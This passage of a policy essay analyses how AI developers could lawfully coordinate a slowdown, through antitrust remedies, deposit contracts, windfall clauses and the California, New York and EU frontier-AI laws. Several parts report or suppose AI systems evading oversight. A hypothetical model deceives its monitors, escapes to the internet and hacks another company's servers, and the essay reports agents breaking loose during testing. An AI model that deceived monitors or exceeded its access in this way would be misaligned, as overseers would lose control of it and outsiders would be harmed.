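- Companies would still break the law if they agreed on prices or divided up customers.
- The antitrust agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

Such limits would make it much harder to disguise an ordinary cartel as a safety pact. The leading company could still benefit from a genuine pause, because the pause would preserve its lead. That is a real drawback of the policy, though society might reasonably accept it in return for a lower chance of catastrophe.

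### What could make a pause lawful

Felstead discusses several remedies, which differ mainly in whether they cover an actual pause and whether they stop private lawsuits like *Buist*.

| Remedy | Who must act | Would it cover a joint pause? | Would it protect against private suits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | It could promise a rule-of-reason review by the agencies | No |
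| Business review letter | Justice Department, at a company's request | Only the plan that the company describes | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress, to amend it | Not at present | Partly, by limiting damages |
| Safe harbour in a new statute | Congress | Only if Congress includes pauses | Yes, within its terms |
| Government mandate | Congress | Yes | Largely |

**Guidance.** In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in December 2024 they withdrew them. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into such collaboration, and several respondents asked them to protect AI safety work.

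The old guidelines would not help much with a pause. They offered "safety zones" to companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and to joint research that faced at least three independent competing efforts. A pause is useful only if it covers nearly everyone at the frontier, so an effective pause would fall outside both zones.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department would sue over a proposed plan. The department may reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that developers have been reluctant to ask because a refusal to answer would increase the uncertainty and might invite an investigation. A favourable letter would still be useful for a specific plan, such as a contract with a shared auditor. But the department can later change its position, and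 neither a letter nor guidance binds state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees joint research ventures a rule-of-reason review. Ventures that notify the government can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss. In the example above, that would reduce the damages from 30 to 10 and make the agreement worth signing. The act covers joint testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead proposes amending it to let companies agree on a pause through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, if they can show that the pause is linked to a risk. Congress would also have to state that safety counts as a benefit. Otherwise, a court applying the rule of reason could follow *Professional Engineers* and strike the pause down.

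A 2015 statute lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would create a similar safe harbour for AI companies that exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" in order to prevent, investigate or mitigate it. That wording would cover the notice that a model has failed. Whether it would cover the matching pauses is much less clear, because a promise to stop work is not information or assistance in the ordinary sense.

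If a statute mandated that developers stop at certain capability thresholds, they would not be conspiring by obeying it. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Amodei has since outlined a wait required by law. A mandate would also apply to companies that refuse to join a pact, and the government would enforce it, so rivals would not have to police each other.

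The president may also be able to use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it only as a subject for further study. This option would not need a new statute, but it would need the support of an administration that has called the companies' request moat-digging.

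Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption and thought guidance would be useful. Guidance is probably enough for testing and incident reports, but it is not enough for a binding pause, because a single subscriber could still sue and only Congress can remove that risk.

### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bans agreements that restrict competition. But it exempts agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, if the companies can show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that they have not eliminated competition. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to let washing machine makers jointly abandon their least efficient models, partly because of the benefit to the environment.

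A pause would therefore have a more clearly defined defence in Europe than in the United States. That defence might still fail, because if every frontier developer stopped work on new models, little competition would remain in the most important part of the market. A waiver from the US government would not be enough for American developers, because they also sell in Europe, where the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

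## Contracts that change what racing pays

Even if antitrust law let developers agree on a slower pace, they would still need terms that leave each of them better off keeping the agreement than breaking it. At L = 100, a developer gains 6 by racing against a slow rival, so a contract has to either take more than 6 from a developer that races or divide the prize differently.

### From promise to contract

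Courts enforce a promise when its terms are definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone broke them, when another party gave something in return and can sue, and when the law offers a remedy. Company safety frameworks mostly fail the second condition. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to halt, its rivals had no claim because they had given it nothing in return.

The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, a payment that puts the injured party where it would have been if the other had kept its word. Damages work well enough for a late delivery of steel, but after human extinction no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) points out that even if people survive, bankruptcy caps a company's losses, which weakens the threat. So the contract has to deter companies beforehand. It has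 to define the breach as something that comes before the harm, such as starting a training run above an agreed size, and ensure that the money can be collected at that point.

### A deposit that a racer forfeits

One way to make sure the money can be collected is to take it at the start. The two developers each deposit an amount D with an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds the money until it learns who should get it, and both promise to go slowly. If both keep the promise, they get their deposits back. If only one races, its deposit goes to the other developer. If both race, both deposits go to a third party, such as a fund for safety research.

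| Situation at L = 100 | No deposit | Deposit D | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer, if both go slowly | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| The racer, if only one races | 53 | 53 − D | 43 |
| The slow developer, if the other races | 2 | 2 + D | 12 |
| Each developer, if both race | 20 | 20 − D | 10 |

If its rival goes slowly, a developer does better by going slowly too when 47 exceeds 53 − D, so the deposit D must be above 6. If its rival races, going slowly is better when 2 + D exceeds 20 − D, so D must be above 9. A plain fine would have to exceed 18 in this second case. The deposit can be half as large because a developer that races against a racer loses both its own deposit and its claim to its rival's. At D = 10, each developer does best by going slowly whatever its rival does, and if both go slowly, the contract costs them only the interest on their deposits. In the assurance game at L = 300,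 any deposit above 4 is enough.

Inspectors may miss a breach, however. Suppose an inspection succeeds with probability q, and a successful inspection identifies everyone who raced. The expected transfer is then qD, so D must exceed 9/q, which is 18 if inspections succeed half the time and 36 if they succeed a quarter of the time. If inspectors instead catch each racer separately with probability one half, D must exceed 24 rather than 18, because a racer that escapes notice can collect the deposit of one that is caught. The escrow agent should therefore pay a developer only after inspectors have examined it as thoroughly as the developer whose deposit it would receive.

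American courts also limit the deposit, because they enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, not a punishment. In the example, a lone racer lowers its rival's payoff by 45, from 47 to 2. A deposit of up to 45 therefore looks defensible, and would be large enough for detection rates as low as 20%. Real developers would find it much harder to prove their losses from a rival's racing.

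Developers might also have trouble funding the deposit. If the prize of 100 stood for $1 trillion, a deposit of 10 would be $100 billion. For comparison, Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion. Developers could pledge shares instead of cash, but then a breach would make one developer a part-owner of its competitor.

### Signing only if the others sign

One developer has to sign the deposit contract first. If developer A signs and developer B never does, A is worse off than if it had not signed. A gets 2 if it keeps its word while B races. If A races too, it forfeits its deposit of 10 and ends up with 10, but it could have had 20 without signing.

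An assurance contract removes this risk because it binds its signatories only once enough others have signed. Crowdfunding sites use the same device when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. If A signs first, A has no duty to go slowly and still gets 20 until B signs, when both get 47. B gains nothing by holding out, because A won't be bound to go slowly while B races, so B cannot get the 53 that a lone racer would.

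Developers who sign an assurance contract only have to count signatures to know whether it binds them. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to match careful competitors, so it has to judge the evidence about each of them.

The required number of signatures is harder to choose when there are many developers. If all ten developers must sign, any one of them can block the contract or demand special terms for joining. If only eight must sign, each would prefer to be one of the two that don't. An assurance contract gives developers a reason to sign but not to comply afterwards, so at L = 100 it still needs the deposit.

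### Sharing the winnings

Deposits punish racing, but a contract could also make winning less valuable. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. They illustrated it with brackets that work like those of an income tax:

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Part of that slice to give away |
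|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output is about $100 trillion, a company that made a $2 trillion profit in a year would owe $9 billion on the second slice and $200 billion on the third, or about 10% of its profit in total. A company can sign such a promise cheaply today because it will probably never owe anything.

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI, and their illustrative brackets would do little to slow a race. In the two-developer example at L = 100, going slowly becomes the best response to a slow rival only if the winner must give away at least about 32% of the prize, and to a racing rival only if the share is at least about 78%. Under those brackets, the average rate passes 32% only when profits exceed roughly $17 trillion a year, and it never reaches 78%.

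Sharing the prize with the loser works much better. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a windfall clause as an equal split between the leader and the follower. With this split, whoever wins, a lone racer gets 27.5 instead of 53, and its slow rival also gets 27.5. Going slowly is then best in every case, even with no penalty for racing, because racing brings extra danger and no extra prize. But a developer that expects to win is hard to persuade to sign.

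OpenAI adopted a limit of this general kind in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns at up to 100 times their money. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the cap as a way to avoid an incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that it was "terribly constraining", noting in a 2019 email that GeekWire found in court files that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 eliminated the caps, which had cost investors almost nothing when they accepted them but might later have cost them a great deal. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, the caps might eventually have brought OpenAI's nonprofit trillions of dollars. The nonprofit got some extra shares in return for losing them.

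### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. This is a more direct remedy for racing. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It would settle the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

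OpenAI's charter lacks most of the terms a contract needs. It does not specify who decides whether Anthropic, for instance, is value-aligned, or who estimates its chance of success. It names no partner that could sue and sets no penalty. OpenAI can also revise its principles when it likes. Altman published a new set in April 2026, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as increasingly concerned with the present.

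The charter's idea is better than its drafting. Suppose that at L = 100 the follower drops out and the leader, with no competitor, goes slowly, so the chance of catastrophe is 2%. If the follower gets none of the prize, its payoff is −2, compared with 20 if both race, so it has no reason to keep its promise to drop out. If the leader hands over a little more than 22% of the prize, the follower does better than by racing, and the leader still gets about 74. Both would gain from this deal, so the charter's main omission may be that it doesn't offer the follower a share of the prize for dropping out.

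### A matchmaker that charges for speed

Kapelko's own proposal pays developers to cooperate. It starts from a race in which each developer may release a system early for fear that the other will do so first. In a certain range of values for the prize, both race even though the expected result is a loss. Kapelko calls this range the "Suicide Region". If S is the follower's share of the prize, I the cost of building the system, H the harm from a failure and π the chance of a safe release, the region exists whenever

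(1 − π)H > I × S/(1 − 2S).

For example, if the follower gets 20%, the system costs 10 and a failure costs 100, any chance of failure above about 3.3% is enough.

In the proposal, a matchmaker pairs developers that could usefully share computing power, data or discoveries. Sharing makes both projects more valuable but brings release closer. The matchmaker therefore charges a fee equal to the extra expected harm, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, and spends it on alignment research. The research raises π until the region closes.

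Participation is voluntary, so developers use the matchmaker if its fee is less than both the cost of finding and checking a partner themselves and their gain from the deal. Kapelko expects large developers to meet both conditions easily, but this is doubtful when the potential harm is extreme. Suppose two projects worth 50 each gain 10% by pooling resources, or 10 in total, while their value grows by 50% a year. On Kapelko's approximations, the deal brings release forward by about 0.4 years. If two years of safety research would have given a 63% chance of a safe release, the lost time lowers that chance by about 7 percentage points. With H at 100, the correct fee is about 7, and the deal goes ahead. With H at 300, the fee is about 22, which is more than the whole gain, so the developers decline and the research fund receives no money. Society is better off without that deal, but the developers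 are still racing.

Two developers that met through the matchmaker might also make their next deal directly to save the fee. The matchmaker would exclude them from later deals, much as diamond dealers shut out a cheat without going to court. Exclusion deters developers only while they care about later deals. If a developer values each period 90% as much as the one before, all future periods together are worth nine times the present one, but at 10% they are worth only a ninth of it. A developer that expects to win the race within months will discount the future almost that heavily.

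The scheme can also backfire, since some alignment research makes models more capable. Kapelko proves that above a critical degree of this overlap, arranging more deals can't make safety catch up. The matchmaker would have to measure the overlap for every grant, and Kapelko concedes that researchers have no agreed test for some kinds of work, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

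### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

No one has tested any of these designs with real money at stake. The closest example is a clause in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, under which a great deal depended on whether an AI system had passed a certain level of capability. The clause was meant to deny an investor access to the most powerful systems and did not require anyone to slow down.

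When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to OpenAI's technology only up to AGI. OpenAI said Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI to the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity", as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. The nonprofit's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Anthony Casey, a law professor, warned in 2023 that this could lead to a "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

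| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Rights to the AGI system |
| 2023 | Also the ability to earn early investors about $100 billion | OpenAI's board | Rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | No published definition | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Access to research methods and a share of revenue, but not models |
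| April 2026 | No longer matters for payments | Nobody | No payments |

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes. The news site The Information revealed the profit test in December 2024. The companies could measure profit, but it is a poor guide to danger. A system might be able to take over computer networks long before it could earn $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI did not expect even its first annual profit until 2029.

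Each company also had a stake in the answer. OpenAI could escape its obligations by declaring AGI, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried it would do so too early. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati describe such a declaration as the only risk to Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology until 2030.

Microsoft also had leverage, because it had contributed 85% of the limited partners' money and so had an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. OpenAI needed to restructure by the end of 2025 because a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on it. Under the deal OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models through 2032, including models built after AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI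 pointless, then make it the linchpin* noted that the companies did not define AGI, give the panel any criteria or name its members.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that their terms had not changed, but they changed them two months later. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

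So the clause ended without a breach, a declaration of AGI or a lawsuit. Its vague trigger made it risky for both companies, so both had reason to trade it away. The people it was meant to protect had no say because they were not parties to the contract. Two developers with a deposit contract at L = 100 would be less tempted to cancel it, because each would fall from 47 to 20 if they then raced. But they might well agree to cancel if an outsider began to overtake them, or if both decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought. To prevent that, the contract could require a representative of the public to consent to any cancellation. State attorneys general had such a role in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The profit caps were still removed, but the officials obtained protections that *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes as modest but meaningful.

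The October 2025 deal also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. By June 2026 the company had decided to prove that it could achieve superintelligence on its own, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026). In most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra competitor makes a race more dangerous. The earlier commercial contract may thus have been holding back a competitor until the restriction no longer suited the parties.

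### Empty pockets, slow courts and outsiders

Even with a clear trigger and a ban on renegotiation, a developer might be unable to pay the penalty. If it promises to pay 10 after a breach but has a 50% chance of being bankrupt by then, the expected penalty is 5, which is less than the 6 it gains by racing. The developer in second place is a particular worry because it may go bankrupt if its attempt to overtake fails. A deposit solves this problem, provided that the escrow agent holds it beyond the reach of the developer's other creditors.

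Courts can also take too long. In March 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had breached understandings behind the $38 million he donated (SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial*, 2026). In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge immediately accepted its finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. After 26 months, the court had not decided whether OpenAI had made a promise or broken it. OpenAI's lawyer argued that no evidence showed any restrictions on the donations (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

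In an emergency, judges can order a party to stop much sooner than that, but they need convincing evidence that a breach is under way. Developers could avoid most of the delay by agreeing in advance that the escrow agent will pay as soon as an embedded evaluator reports a breach. The developer that lost the money could dispute the report afterwards.

A contract binds only the developers that sign it. Signatories can reserve the right to resume racing if an outsider gets too close, which protects them from the payoff of 2. But then a single outsider can lead all of them to resume racing.

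### A club that developers have to join

Thomas has an answer to the problem of outsiders, at least within one country. To trade securities, American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees fund most of the policing, and it can fine, suspend or permanently bar a member. The government's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve FINRA's rules, and members can appeal against penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

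For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join a similar body. Thomas suggests building the body from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major American developer except xAI in April 2026. In one example, a developer whose model scores above a threshold on a test for biological risks must run further tests before release. If it releases the model without them, the body can suspend the model and fine the developer.

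Such a body would avoid several weaknesses of a private contract. Members could not leave and carry on developing, and they could not quietly cancel a rule between themselves, since the agency would have the final say. Minor rule changes at FINRA take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, so an AI body could update a trigger much faster than a legislature. Because Congress would have authorised the body, members could also agree on standards without the antitrust risk of a private pact.

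Thomas admits that self-regulators in finance have had scandals. The AI version would have an extra weakness because it might have only a dozen members, each with a seat on the board and considerable political influence. Thomas would add independent directors, protect whistleblowers and rely on an agency willing to intervene. A small membership makes cheating easier to spot, since a fraudster cannot hide among thousands of firms, but it also makes it easier for members to agree that a rule is too strict.

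The rules Thomas suggests mostly concern testing, audits and release. They would stop a developer from gaining customers by skipping tests, but a member could still train its next model as fast as it liked and use that model internally to build the one after it. To change the incentive to race, the body would also need a rule about training, and the penalty for breaking it would have to exceed the same thresholds of 6 and 18 as any other fine. Developers in China would still be outside the body.

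## Transparency and safety laws in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union already have laws for frontier AI developers, though Congress has not set up a body that developers must join. Unlike the White House accord, these laws bind companies that never volunteered, and governments can punish companies that break them. The American laws also legally require developers to keep their own published promises, at least until they change those promises.

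### What the laws require

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the first American law of this kind. It deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evade control.

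New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally went further than California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed it in December after legislators agreed to change it. Amendments in March 2026 removed the ban and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), aligned the act with California's law. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

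The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI. Its strictest rules for model developers concern "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly capable models that could cause harm on a large scale. A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

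| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, plus others that the European Commission designates; no revenue threshold |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish risk assessments at release; report incidents | Similar, plus filing a disclosure statement with the state | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report incidents |
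| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | New protection for employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | No new protection; general labour law applies | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
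| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

The $1 million figure for New York comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. When Hochul signed the original bill, her office announced a higher limit of $3 million for repeat violations.

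California's whistleblower rules are strong for the people they cover. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and give the whistleblower monthly updates. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the rules cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for the narrow coverage, and an analysis by the California State Assembly confirms that one of them removed contractors from the rules.

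### Disclosing a danger or reducing it

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must describe how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors, and it must not make materially false statements about any of this. It can choose weak thresholds or use no outside assessors, as long as it discloses that.

California's SB 53 reduces risk in one indirect way, by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a framework promises a halt, the developer has to halt, but it can also rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop, and the law did not prevent this. New York's law also requires large developers to follow their frameworks, as the law firm Davis Polk notes.

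The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. Under the Code, they must examine at least four risks, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They promise to continue developing, using or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is close to the Seoul pledge, but a regulator can now question the developer's judgment. The public sees less of these judgments than in California, because developers report mainly to the AI Office (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

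None of these laws makes a developer get permission before it trains or releases a model. The California and New York laws also give officials no power to order a halt. But if the European Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can require a developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market. The developer could still sell the model elsewhere or use it to build the next one in an American data centre.

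### Ninety days after a dangerous test result

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue tests an unreleased model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model can help a novice make a biological weapon, a threshold at which the developer's own framework forbids release until better safeguards are in place. The developer does business in California and New York, has signed the Code and plans to sell the model in Europe.

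- **Day 0:** The developer gets the test result. It has no duty to report it immediately to anyone. In California and New York it must follow its framework and hold back the model. Under the Code it must also assess the risk, and stop development if it cannot make the risk acceptable.
- **Day 20:** During further training, the model deceives its monitors, reaches the internet and breaks into another company's servers. Nobody gets hurt. If the incident meets each law's definition, New York must have a report by day 23, the AI Office by day 25 and California by day 35.
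- **Day 40:** The developer decides that its threshold was too strict and changes the framework. California gives it until day 70 to publish the new version and its reasons.
- **Day 60:** The developer releases the model. In California it must publish summaries of its risk assessments by that day, and New York has similar rules. The AI Office must receive a fuller report on why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.
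- **Day 90:** By now California should have a confidential summary of the developer's assessment of the risks from using the model internally. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer has set another reasonable schedule.

Without the break-in, California officials might not have learned of the dangerous result until the model was on sale. The developer avoided a breach on day 60 by changing the threshold in its own rule on day 40. Only the European Union has a regulator that could reject the new threshold as too weak, and it would probably have to do so after the release.

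### The hack that SB 53 missed

The break-in on day 20 resembles the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which SB 53 did not cover. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, but the hack fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

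Deception by a model can count as a reportable incident even if nobody is injured. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that doesn't want to report can dispute each of these conditions. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident late in the process to those that result in harm. This spares companies a lot of paperwork, but it also excludes near misses of those kinds, which are the best warning a regulator could get of an accident that would leave no survivors.

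The thresholds leave other gaps. SB 53 counts the computation used in fine-tuning as well as in the original training run, but an efficient developer could build a model as dangerous as those above the threshold with fewer than 10^26 operations. People disagree about whether computation is still a good guide to capability. A start-up with little revenue must report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it doesn't need a safety framework. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

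The gap in the rules on internal use is more serious if AI systems increasingly build their successors. California requires a developer's framework to address the risks of internal use, but the developer must publish a risk assessment only when it makes the model available to outsiders. Legislators removed an earlier requirement to publish assessments of internal use too. The AI Act applies through the European market, so a model that its developer never sells there can fall outside the law. A developer could therefore race for months using its best models only in its own laboratories, and the public would know little about it.

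### Who reads the reports

Californian developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes. New York's new AI office sits within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Both agencies can hire specialists, but they will compete with companies that pay far more. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will matter well beyond the state.

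SB 53 gives California no right to send inspectors to developers or to test models itself, so the state's expertise is of limited use. New York may get more access, because its financial regulator has what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad power to make further rules.

California's reports also do little to reassure rival developers, because they are exempt from the state's public records law and the annual summaries that start in 2027 will be anonymous. In the assurance game at L = 300, a published framework with a penalty for lying about it may help a little to raise a rival's confidence above the 29% threshold. A confidential report to an emergency agency cannot do this unless the rival expects the state to act on it.

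### Fines and the price of racing

In the two-developer example at L = 100, an expected penalty above 6 keeps developers who are already showing restraint from starting to race. If the prize of 100 again stands for $1 trillion, that penalty is $60 billion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 60,000 violations to reach that amount. Legislators had cut the cap from $10 million, but even that would have been too small to affect a developer's decision about whether to race.

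The European limit is much higher. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, 3% comes to $1.5 billion, or 0.15 on the scale of the example. That is enough to make a company hire more compliance staff, but only a fortieth of what is needed.

Losing the European market would cost far more. Suppose that a fifth of the prize comes from Europe and that a developer that races alone is certain to lose that part. Its payoff falls from 53 to 0.85 × 64 − 15, or about 39, which is less than the 47 it gets by going slowly. The threat would deter a lone racer as long as Europe accounted for more than about 9% of the prize. But if both developers race and both lose Europe, each still gets 12, compared with 2 for going slowly while the other races. So the threat could keep both developers going slowly, but it could not get either to slow down once both were racing.

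This calculation makes the AI Act look stronger than it is, because the Act does not limit how fast companies develop AI. A developer that races but can show that its models are acceptably safe breaks no European rule. Developers also know that banning a model that millions of Europeans use at work would be politically difficult.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It said that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a breach would be especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". In September the group accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of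 control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. It has since admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and heavily edited messages.

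OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take away any profits from the risky ones. Either could hurt OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine, so the old laws may be stronger than the one written for AI.

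Four nonprofits took the same route in November, when they filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The nonprofits cite reports of thousands of incidents in which models acted without human control, and they ask for a court order instead of money. An order covering all five would come closer to solving the coordination problem than one against OpenAI alone, since no defendant would fall behind the others by obeying it.

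The FTC is also relying on an older law, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could be costly and force the company to change how it designs its models.

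The FTC can examine whether a company was honest about its safeguards, but a law against deception may punish a developer that promises a lot and falls short while sparing one that promises nothing. If so, lawyers have a reason to advise against ambitious safety frameworks. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring every large developer to publish a safety framework.

### Do these laws hold back innovation?

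The White House (2026) argues that a patchwork of state rules would hurt American competitiveness, and that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state borders and affects national security. It asks Congress for one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of "fifty discordant ones". The argument has some force. In the example above, a single break-in had three reporting deadlines and potentially three definitions, and the people writing the reports would also need to fix the problem.

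But the duties are modest, and most of them fall on large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.04% for one with $50 billion. Most leading developers published frameworks before the laws required it. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI, which had opposed it, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York also decided to follow California, so state laws differ less than critics feared.

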